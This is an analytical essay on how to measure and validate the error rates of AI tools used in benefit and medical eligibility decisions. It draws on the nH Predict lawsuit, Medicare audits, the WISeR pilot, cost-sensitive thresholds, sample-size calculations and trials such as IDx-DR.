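The 90% would be a fair estimate for all refusals if patients who appealed were typical of those who didn't, but nobody has shown that they were. Families may appeal mainly when a doctor tells them the refusal is clearly wrong, which would make 90% too high. But the patients who need care most may be too frail to appeal, so strong cases may also be missing from the appeals.

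nH Predict estimates a number of days, so its error is the gap between that estimate and the days a patient needs. The insurer decides separately whether to stop paying, so even a correct figure for denials would not be an error rate for the tool. UnitedHealth relies on this distinction in its reply. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the subsidiary responsible for the tool, who said it was false that the company uses the tool to make adverse coverage decisions. Optum says that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, and that nH Predict helps caregivers plan a patient's recovery.

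If so, nH Predict is decision support, and physicians are responsible for any wrong denials. But the newsletter reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the Optum company that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Both accounts could be true, because a physician may sign every denial while the people managing the case try to match the tool's projection.

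The plaintiffs are now receiving documents that could resolve this. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted six of their seven categories of request in whole or in part. UnitedHealth must produce its analyses of nH Predict, records of its internal AI review board, and evaluation and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. The judge refused to make the company disclose the source code. Not having the code hinders the measurement of wrong denials less than it might seem, because a reviewer can judge whether a patient qualified for care without knowing how a program estimated the length of stay.

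The order also covers the names of staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. Independent physicians could estimate the error rate by reviewing those members' medical records, as long as nobody chose the 300 because their complaints were strong.

No trial has yet tested the 90% figure. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the families' claims for breach of contract to continue. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the parties spent the summer of 2026 moving towards class certification, the stage at which the court decides whether the families can sue on behalf of everyone affected.

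### Better evidence from Medicare Advantage

The US health department's watchdog has since published appeal figures from a much larger group of patients in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026). The report covers requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers reviewed enrolled 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage membership, according to the professional association PALTmed (2026).

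The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

The 97% figure does not confirm the lawsuit's claim. These requests were for admission, while the lawsuit is about ending care that had already begun, and the investigators named naviHealth but did not mention nH Predict. Insurers also reversed these denials themselves, and an insurer may do this because new documents arrived or because a dispute costs more than the care. The HHS Office of Inspector General cautiously concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the refusals nobody appealed were a cause for concern.

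Reversal rates also vary widely. According to a companion report summarised by the American Hospital Association, insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where rates ranged from 14% to 86%.

KFF, a health policy research group, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023 for prior authorization, the approval a plan requires before it will cover a treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. These figures don't show how many of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong.

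| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | about 12% | just over 80% | about 10% | about 98% |

The nursing facility figures are far more informative than the complaint's because more appeals raise the lowest possible error rate. If the reversals were correct, at least one refusal in six was wrong. The highest possible error rate hardly changes, because most people still don't appeal.

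The same inspector general narrowed the range by a different method in a 2022 audit, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Investigators randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records when a case needed clinical judgement. They checked each request against Medicare's coverage rules, regardless of whether the patient had appealed.

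Reviewers found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's rules. Of the refused payments, 18% had met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria stricter than Medicare's, for example by requiring an X-ray before more advanced imaging. Others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough to approve the request.

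With 250 cases, the 13% has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. That is a far better estimate than any appeal rate can give, and it is much lower than the reversal rates. Even so, if 13% of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 were wrong, more than 400,000 requests should have succeeded.

The audit can't show whether nH Predict makes more mistakes than other methods, because UnitedHealth deployed the tool in July 2019, a month after the week the investigators sampled. The audit also covered only denials, so an insurer could have improved its result by approving everyone, including people who didn't meet the rules.

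### How Medicare checks its AI vendors

Medicare is now paying private companies to use AI in the same kind of decision. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, in six states. Doctors there who want assurance of payment for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, must first ask one of six technology companies. The pilot is scheduled to run until the end of 2031.

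CMS chose several of the right things to measure. It audits the vendors' decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria and uses the results in a quality score. It also plans to survey doctors and patients, and to track appeal results and later signs that a refused patient's problem persisted, such as more surgery or new painkiller prescriptions. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

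However, the payment formula rewards vendors for refusing treatment. They earn a percentage of what Medicare would have paid for the treatments they refuse, after a deduction for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts that share at up to 25% and quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

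A poor quality score does little to offset this, because it reduces a vendor's payments by only 5% to 10%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the guide that sets these penalties after suing CMS for records of the pilot.

Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000, the deduction is 3% and the vendor's share is 25%. Each refusal that stands earns the vendor 1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $242.50. A 10% penalty reduces that to $218.25. If careless refusals cost the vendor the full penalty but raise its total number of refusals by more than about 11%, it still earns more than before.

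CMS can respond to this objection because it doesn't rely on the quality score alone. It can withhold payment from a vendor or expel it, and the vendor must pay for handling resubmissions. The vendor also loses its payment for any refusal that a resubmission or an appeal overturns, but this protection works only if someone resubmits or appeals. To appeal, the doctor must first provide the treatment without assurance of payment and then bill for it. If the patient gives up on the treatment instead, the vendor keeps its payment for the refusal.

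Records from Medicare's AI experiment show a troubled start, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September 2026, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One answer due in three days took 83. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited.

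Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* puts the approval rate of one contractor there at 47%. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS told Virtix in a letter of 17 March that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Hanson adds that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

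CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan and gave lateness as the reason. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Parker Poe, says the company had missed the 72-hour deadline for decisions. Lateness is easier to check than accuracy because every request carries a date, while checking accuracy takes a clinician with the patient's records. According to Healthcare Dive, members of Congress have had to ask CMS when it will release the results of its audits.

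In a research letter in *JAMA*, described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, researchers compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Use of the targeted services fell by about 20%, and use of other services did not change significantly, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall. The researchers could not tell how much of the lost treatment was wasteful and how much legitimate, and CMS would record both as savings.

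### Why a high denial rate is not an error rate

A denial rate can't show that people were refused wrongly unless we know something about their requests. Virtix's critics may be right that it refuses people wrongly, but they treat its denial rate as evidence of this.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 300 don't meet the criteria. One company refuses exactly those 300 and makes no mistakes. Another refuses 300 people who do meet the criteria and approves the 300 who don't. Both companies have a denial rate of 30%, but the second has decided 600 cases wrongly.

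A low denial rate doesn't show that decisions are accurate either. Before WISeR launched, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. Automatic approval avoids wrongful denials without assessing any of the requests.

Differences in denial rates are still a good reason to investigate. Rates among the insurers in the nursing facility review ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% from everyone else. These gaps may reflect different patients or different standards, and the inspector general asked CMS to find out which.

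A sudden change in the denial rate is stronger evidence that some decisions were wrong. A Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. If the patients and the rules stayed much the same, the insurer denied many people care that it would previously have covered. Either the old or the new decisions in such cases were wrong, but the rate can't show which.

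A denial rate sets a minimum number of wrongful denials when someone knows how many applicants are ineligible. If a vendor refuses 53% of requests and an independent review finds that only 20% fail the criteria, then at least 33 of every 100 requests were wrongly denied. This minimum depends on the accuracy of the review.

### A random audit

An agency that wants to settle such disputes should have outsiders re-assess a random sample of its decisions. The 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage shows that this is feasible. The agency would need to extend the audit's method to approvals, and the reviewers should not know the original decision.

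A body independent of the agency and the vendor draws the sample, so that neither can steer the auditors towards easy cases. It samples approvals and denials separately, because denials are usually fewer and a simple random sample might contain too few of them. It selects cases regardless of whether anybody complained.

Staff then restore each file to its state on the day of the decision. They remove the result, the system's score, the decision letter and any trace of an appeal. Otherwise, a reviewer may start from the system's score, such as a 12% chance of qualifying, or defer to a tribunal that later sided with the applicant.

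At least two reviewers, trained in the legal criteria, decide each case independently, and a third settles disagreements. Reviewers should be allowed to answer that the criteria support either result, because forcing a verdict on borderline cases would add errors that reflect ambiguity in the law more than faults in the system.

For a random part of the sample, a clinician also examines the applicant or visits them at home. This reveals the missing letter from the neurologist, and shows how often a decision is consistent with the file but wrong for the person. It should happen soon after the decision, since people's health changes.

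Finally, the auditors scale their results up to the full caseload. Suppose an agency made 10,000 decisions, and reviewers examined 400 approvals and 400 denials.

| | All decisions | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 8,000 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 400 |
| Denials | 2,000 | 400 | 52 (13%) | 260 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 72 | 660 |

The scaled estimate of the error rate is 6.6%. Dividing 72 by 800 would give 9%, which is too high because the sample contains a disproportionate number of denials. The audit also gives sensitivity and specificity, which can't be calculated from an appeal rate. The agency approved an estimated 7,600 of 7,860 eligible applicants, a sensitivity of about 97%, and refused an estimated 1,740 of 2,140 ineligible applicants, a specificity of about 81%. In this example, false approvals outnumber false denials, and an audit confined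 to denials would have missed all the false approvals.

The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject 5% of sound decisions, even a flawless system will appear to have an error rate of 5%. The agency can reduce this problem by mixing in decisions made by human assessors, without telling the reviewers which are which. The reviewers' mistakes will then inflate both error rates by similar amounts, so the agency can still compare the system with the assessors. For a fair comparison, the agency should randomly assign applicants to the assessors or the system.

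Reviewers with the same training as the human assessors may still share their habits, and would then mark the software down whenever it avoided an error they all make. Including reviewers from outside the agency's usual pool would help reduce this bias, as would using later events to check any criterion they can confirm.

For nH Predict, the auditors would sample from all patients for whom the tool produced an estimate, including those whose care UnitedHealth kept funding. Physicians would read each patient's record up to a particular day, without seeing the estimate or the insurer's decision, and judge whether the patient still met Medicare's rules for nursing care on that day. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen denials would show what share were wrong, give or take about seven percentage points either way, whereas the appeal figures in the complaint leave a range of almost 100 points.

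## How low must the error rate be, and how many cases does it take to show it?

The acceptable error rate for eligibility decisions varies between programmes, because wrong refusals and wrong approvals do different amounts of harm in each. Someone has to weigh those harms first. That judgement determines how likely it must be that an applicant is ineligible before the system refuses them, and the agency can then work out how many test cases it needs.

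### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a system estimates that an applicant is ineligible with probability p. If the agency refuses him, it makes a false denial with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × C(false denial). If it approves him, the expected cost is p × C(false approval). Assuming correct decisions cost nothing, refusal does less expected harm only when

(1 − p) × C(false denial) < p × C(false approval)

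which rearranges to

p > C(false denial) / (C(false denial) + C(false approval))

If a false denial is nine times as bad as a false approval, the threshold for denial is a 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, probability of ineligibility. An applicant who is 80% likely to be ineligible should then be approved, because denying him has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while approving him has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

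Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for software that sorts cases into two classes. The costs needn't be money, and could include wasted time or the severity of an illness, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. For example, an agency counts the same money twice if it records a wrongly paid benefit as a loss and also records that sum as a gain whenever it refuses an ineligible person.

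The cost of an error can also differ between applicants. In Australian home care, placing someone one funding level too low or too high can change their funding by about 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that a system can handle such differences by using a separate threshold for each case.

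A system that looks accurate can do worse than approving everyone once its errors are weighted. The imaginary system in the first section decided 93.5% of 1,000 cases correctly, with 35 false denials and 30 false approvals. If a false denial counts nine times as much as a false approval, the weighted total is 35 × 9 + 30 = 345. Approving all 1,000 applicants would have produced 300 false approvals and no false denials, for a total of 300, although a real agency that approved everyone would soon attract more ineligible applicants. The system does worse because 11.5% of its refusals are wrong, while the threshold allows at most a 10% chance of error in any one refusal.

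The threshold works only if the system's probabilities are right, and they can become wrong when an agency uses the system in a new region. Suppose developers train it in a region where 30% of applicants are ineligible, and it gives one man a 92% probability of being ineligible. In a region where only 10% are ineligible, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate reduces that to about 75%. Under the threshold, the agency should refuse him in the first region but approve him in the second.

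Refusing applicants only when they are at least 90% likely to be ineligible does not guarantee nine false approvals for every false denial. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) makes this point about criminal trials, where many lawyers had assumed that convicting only at 91% certainty would free ten guilty people for each innocent person convicted. The ratio depends on how well the jury tells guilty from innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose a system gives 200 applicants a 95% probability of being ineligible and another 800 a 1% probability. If those probabilities are accurate, a system that follows the rule in every case will refuse 10 eligible applicants among the 200 and approve 8 ineligible ones among the 800, so false denials will outnumber false approvals.

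### Who sets the ratio

A statistician can estimate how many wrongly refused people go into hospital and how much an average wrong approval costs, but those estimates don't determine how much public money is worth spending to prevent one broken hip. That is a judgement about what the public owes to people who need help, so legislators or ministers who are accountable for it should make it after hearing from the people affected. A vendor that earns more from refusals, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, is the least suitable party to make it.

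Courts treat a similar choice as a question of values. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong a state's evidence must be to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court described a standard of proof as a way to allocate the risk of error. In an ordinary dispute over money, the two sides share that risk roughly equally, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. For commitment, the Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, without giving a percentage, because wrongful confinement can injure a person far more than a failure to confine him harms the state.

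Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50%. A developer who never discusses the ratio has therefore treated a lost benefit and an undeserved one as equally bad.

Officials could object that applicants normally have to prove their eligibility, and that a 90% threshold would make the agency pay people who probably don't qualify. The objection is serious if the system can only approve or deny. If it can also refer cases to a human assessor, the threshold limits what the system may do alone and leaves the legal test unchanged. Suppose a false approval does 1 unit of harm, a false denial does 9, and a referral does 0.3 through staff time and delay. If assessors always decide referred cases correctly, the system should deny only when the probability that the applicant is ineligible is above about 97%, approve when it is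 below 30%, and refer everyone in between. If assessors make mistakes, the system should refer fewer cases.

### Harm that can't be undone

One reason the Supreme Court didn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt in *Addington* was that doctors, family and friends would have continuing opportunities to get a wrongful commitment corrected. By the same reasoning, an agency should need more certainty when nobody can correct its mistake in time. If q is the share of false denials that someone corrects in time,

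C(false denial) = q × cost if corrected + (1 − q) × cost if never corrected

Suppose a false approval does 1 unit of harm, a corrected false denial 4 and an uncorrected one 24. If appeals correct three quarters of false denials, the average harm of a false denial is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24 = 9, and the threshold for denial is 90%. If appeals correct only a quarter, the average harm rises to 19 and the threshold to 95%. An agency that makes appeals harder should therefore have to be more certain before it denies anyone.

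People who are wrongly refused benefits may die before an appeal can correct the mistake. GAO, the US congressional auditor, found that 109,725 people who had appealed a refusal of disability benefits died before receiving a final decision between the 2008 and 2019 fiscal years. About 48,000 went bankrupt while waiting between 2014 and 2019. The figures don't show how many of these refusals were wrong, or that the wait caused the deaths.

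In assisted dying, the irreversible error is a false approval, so the high threshold applies to approving. If a false approval is 999 times as bad as a false denial, the system should approve only people who are at least 99.9% likely to meet the criteria. If no number of wrongly refused requests could outweigh one wrongful death, then no assessor who can make mistakes, whether a doctor or software, should approve anyone.

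### A tool that is "87% correct"

A reported accuracy figure may not apply to the eligibility decision. *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, published by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in February 2025, describes a tool used on claims for a benefit for people whose health limits their work. Claimants type their medical conditions into a free-text box. The tool matches each entry to the closest condition on a departmental list, and the match goes into the benefit system when the claim is registered. An official then reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit.

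The first version compared spellings and matched only 35% of conditions correctly. Slides by Anderton, a delivery lead at the DWP unit responsible for the tool, show that it matched "complex PTSD" to "coma" and "torn rotator cuff" to "termination of pregnancy". Its replacement compares meanings by converting the entry into a list of 384 numbers and finding the listed condition with the most similar numbers. DWP calls it a large language model, but it doesn't generate text.

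DWP tested the new version on 360 entries, and 87% of the matches were correct, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points either way. About 47 matches were wrong. The test did not measure whether claimants qualified for the benefit, which depends on how far a condition limits a person's work. Two people whose asthma was correctly matched may deserve opposite decisions, and a claimant with a wrong match may still get the right decision if the official notices the error.

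So the 87% figure doesn't mean that the tool gets 13% of eligibility decisions wrong. The confusion is understandable, because DWP states in its own record both that the tool makes no decision and that the system, overseen by an official, is deciding eligibility. The Independent quoted the 87% in *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, a story about approving and refusing claims. A DWP spokesperson told the newspaper that caseworkers always make the award decisions.

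The figure also counts every wrong match equally. Recording high blood pressure as high cholesterol might change nothing, while recording PTSD as a coma could send an official looking for the wrong evidence. To learn how much the errors matter, DWP would have to count the wrong matches officials miss and how many of those change an award. The slides mention 15,000 cases in ten days. If each contained one condition and 13% of the matches were wrong, officials would have had about 1,950 wrong matches to catch.

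DWP acknowledges that its test set was small. It had agreed to check a sample of matches after launch, but the record lists this check as outstanding because operational staff seemed content with the tool's accuracy. The same record gives a monthly average accuracy of 91.4% and includes the claim that staff constantly review it. An outsider can't tell whether the tool has improved without knowing who checked the matches behind that figure and how many they checked.

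### How many cases are enough

A test with no errors doesn't prove that a system makes none. If its true error rate is r, it gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this "rule of three". They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in a large series, or 12 in 100 in a small one.

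To show that a system wrongly denies fewer than 1% of eligible people, a tester needs to test it on about 300 eligible people and find no errors. Ineligible applicants don't count, since the system can't wrongly deny them. If only one applicant in ten is eligible, the tester needs about 3,000 applicants to find 300 eligible ones.

Even a good system, with a true error rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases. A sensible plan therefore allows for some errors, which requires a larger sample.

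| Errors found | Relevant cases needed to show a rate under 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 5 | about 1,050 |

These numbers assume the cases are independent, and 300 files from one hospital may not be. If the hospital's doctors all use the same report template, a system that can read that template may succeed on every file and fail at the next hospital.

Comparing a system with human assessors takes many more cases. Suppose assessors are wrong 10% of the time, and the agency will accept a system that is worse by no more than two percentage points, a standard known as non-inferiority. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is worse than this, and a 90% chance of passing one that equals the assessors. The first requirement contributes 1.96 to the formula and the second 1.28:

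n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 4,700

A two-point margin requires 4,700 cases for the system and another 4,700 for the assessors. If both decide the same cases and exactly one of them is wrong in 10% of them, about 2,600 cases in total are enough. With separate groups, halving the margin to one point quadruples the sample to about 19,000 cases per group, and a five-point margin reduces the sample to about 760 per group.

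A vendor with a small budget will prefer the wide margin, but choosing a margin also means deciding how much harm to permit. For an agency with 2.2 million claims a year, like the US Social Security Administration, an error rate two percentage points higher would mean 44,000 more wrong decisions a year. The agency should also test false denials separately. Otherwise a system could pass by preventing many false approvals while refusing more people who qualify. If 70% of applicants are eligible, getting 4,700 eligible people in each group requires about 6,700 applicants per group.

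An independent panel would have to judge more than 9,000 cases for the basic comparison. That is expensive, but the number is less than half a percent of the claims the American agency receives in a year. A small agency might have to pool its cases with those of other agencies.

### Small groups

Accuracy is much harder to test for rare conditions. If one applicant in 1,000 has a particular disease and qualifies, finding 300 such people takes about 300,000 applicants. The Social Security Administration receives that many claims in seven weeks, but an agency with 20,000 a year would need 15 years. If the agency finds only 30 such people and the system decides all their cases correctly, the true error rate for that group could still be about 10%.

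A large test can miss a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a system is wrong for 40% of applicants with rare conditions, who make up 2% of the total, and for 5% of other applicants. Its overall error rate is 5.7%. In a test of 1,000 people, about 20 would have rare conditions, and they would account for about eight of the 57 errors. Evaluators would notice the problem only if they checked that group's results separately.

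Hiding personal details from the software doesn't solve this. DWP argues that its matching tool has a low risk of bias because it doesn't receive the claimant's name, address or gender. But the tool could still be worse at matching conditions that mostly affect women, and DWP can't tell who got the wrong matches from a log containing only conditions. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department admitted that another model, which looks for fraud in Universal Credit, disproportionately flags overseas claimants as high-risk. DWP would need error rates for each group to find out whether more of those flags are mistaken.

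Testers can collect extra cases from small groups, or combine conditions that limit people in similar ways. Combining them assumes that the system handles them equally well, which may be false. If a group will never have enough cases, the agency can let the system approve its members but send possible refusals to a human assessor. There may be no proof that human assessors are accurate on rare conditions either, but an assessor can ask a specialist.

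### Must software beat the people it replaces?

Many people want software to make fewer mistakes than humans do. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital where an algorithm for diagnosing knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. In an informal poll, 44 staff said they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans but only 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had found error rates of 10% to 14% for human readers and 13% for the algorithm, so neither would have met the staff's standard for AI.

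Most doctors in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* wanted AI to outperform the average specialist. For screening, about a fifth of radiologists and dermatologists and a tenth of ophthalmologists wanted it to outperform the best specialist. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of whom had macular disease, to rank ways of deciding on further treatment. They cared most about the error rate and a second check, and least about whether a human or AI read the scan first. They were volunteers, and more than half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. These surveys show what people will accept, but an applicant who loses his income because of a mistake is just as badly off whether a person or an AI made it.

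The main argument for parity, meaning that software should only have to match the average assessor, is that a stricter standard can keep a less accurate process in place. If assessors wrongly deny 10% of eligible people and a system wrongly denies 8%, an agency that insists on 5% leaves applicants with the 10% error rate. A system that is only as accurate as assessors could still help by deciding faster. Americans waited an average of 231 days for a first disability decision in 2024, so an answer within a week would spare many people months without income.

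If an agency requires software to match its best assessor, it first has to identify that assessor, which is hard. If 50 assessors all have a true error rate of 10% and an auditor checks 100 decisions by each, the top scorer will probably appear to be wrong only about 4% of the time, purely by luck. Requiring the software to match that 4% would hold it to a standard that none of the assessors meets.

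Opponents of parity point out that one system repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same position. Two women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* raised this fear, contrasting it with a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day. If each human assessor had a 10% chance of refusing an eligible applicant, and their errors were independent, she would have a 1% chance of being refused twice in a row. Software that refused her once would refuse her again. Human errors aren't fully independent, because some cases are difficult for everyone, so the real difference is smaller.

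Software and people also tend to fail on different cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultants and an AI system disagreed on 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 and the consultant in 145. So replacing assessors with an equally accurate system can change who gets the wrong decision.

A lower overall error rate wouldn't remove this danger. A system that is wrong only 3% of the time may still refuse everyone whose illness comes and goes. Random audits and separate tests for different groups would find that fault.

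An average can also improve while one group loses badly:

| Eligible applicants | Wrongly denied by assessors | Wrongly denied by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 with common conditions | 950 (10%) | 760 (8%) |
| 500 with rare conditions | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) |
| 10,000 in total | 1,000 (10%) | 960 (9.6%) |

The system passes a test of average parity but wrongly denies four times as many people with rare conditions as assessors do. Rejecting it altogether would mean 190 more false denials among people with common conditions. The agency would do best to use the system for common conditions and keep assessors for rare ones, which would reduce total false denials to 810.

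This works only if the agency can identify the vulnerable group in advance. It can sort applicants by diagnosis, but not easily by how poorly they describe their symptoms. If such applicants fare worse under the AI and nobody can separate them from the rest, the choice is between more errors overall and more errors for a group that may already be disadvantaged. A legislature could reasonably accept more errors overall to protect that group.

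Matching the average assessor's error rate is a defensible minimum if the agency weights errors by the harm they cause and tests the AI separately on each group it can identify. A stricter standard makes sense where mistakes are irreversible, as long as human assessors have to meet it too.

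## What studies should an AI system pass before it decides alone?

An AI system should pass a series of studies before it decides eligibility alone. The first study tests it on old files, where its mistakes harm nobody, and the last tests it on real applicants. Each study can reveal a fault that the earlier ones miss.

| Study | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test on past cases | The system memorised its training cases and can't judge new ones |
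| External validation | It works only in the places that supplied its training data |
| Silent trial | It fails on live files, which are often incomplete on the day of the decision |
| Prospective comparison with assessors | It fails when ordinary staff or applicants supply the information, or it makes more mistakes than the people it would replace |
| Randomised trial | It decides accurately, but applicants end up worse off |
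| Monitoring after launch | It used to work and has since got worse |

### From old files to live cases

In a test on past cases, developers run the system on files they kept out of its training. The right answers should come from an independent panel, not from the agency's past decisions. However, the test files usually come from the same offices as the training files and share their quirks. If one office stamps "priority" on the files of people it expects to approve, a system could learn to rely on the stamp, do well on that office's other files and fail everywhere else.

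External validation tests a system on people and places that played no part in building it. A well-known failure at this stage is the sepsis warning score sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the score on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the alert level they examined, the score missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all hospital stays.

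Results in other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first version. Epic released a second version in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These results are much better, but performance still differed a lot between institutions and many alerts were false. The researchers advised every hospital to validate the model locally. A benefits agency should do the same, including in the offices whose records look least like the developer's.

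Even an external validation normally uses completed case files. An old disability claim may contain a specialist's report that arrived three weeks after the decision. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases and nobody acts on its output, so it has only the information the agency has at the time. The trial also shows how often the system can't produce a result, perhaps because a scanned letter is illegible.

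A silent trial can still overstate the system's performance if experienced assessors collect the information, because applicants may have to fill in the form themselves once the agency stops using assessors. In a prospective comparison, researchers therefore recruit new applicants and collect their information the way the agency will after launch. The system and human assessors decide the same cases separately. A panel that has seen neither set of decisions also judges each case, and both are scored against the panel's judgements. The agency sets the pass marks before anyone sees the data.

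### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease, is the closest medical precedent for replacing clinical judgement with AI. It examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the level at which a patient should see a specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose without a clinician interpreting the images.

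*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

For the reference standard, certified photographers took three-dimensional images that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them, and the majority decided. The centre also checked a separate scan for swelling. None of the readers saw the system's results.

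IDx paid for the trial and had ties to some of its authors, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the company away from the results until the end. The team had also discussed its targets with the FDA in advance. The system was to detect the disease in 85% of patients who had it (sensitivity) and correctly rule it out in 82.5% of those who did not (specificity).

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
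|---|---|---|---|
| System detected disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| System cleared the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The system found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease. The official sensitivity, estimated with a statistical model, was 87.2%. Specificity was 90.7% after correcting for the team's recruitment of extra patients with high blood sugar, which it had done to get enough cases of disease. The system missed one of the 38 patients whose photographs indicated that their sight was in danger.

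The trial didn't prove that the system's sensitivity exceeds the 85% target, because the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial did pass its formal test, which was easier and required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

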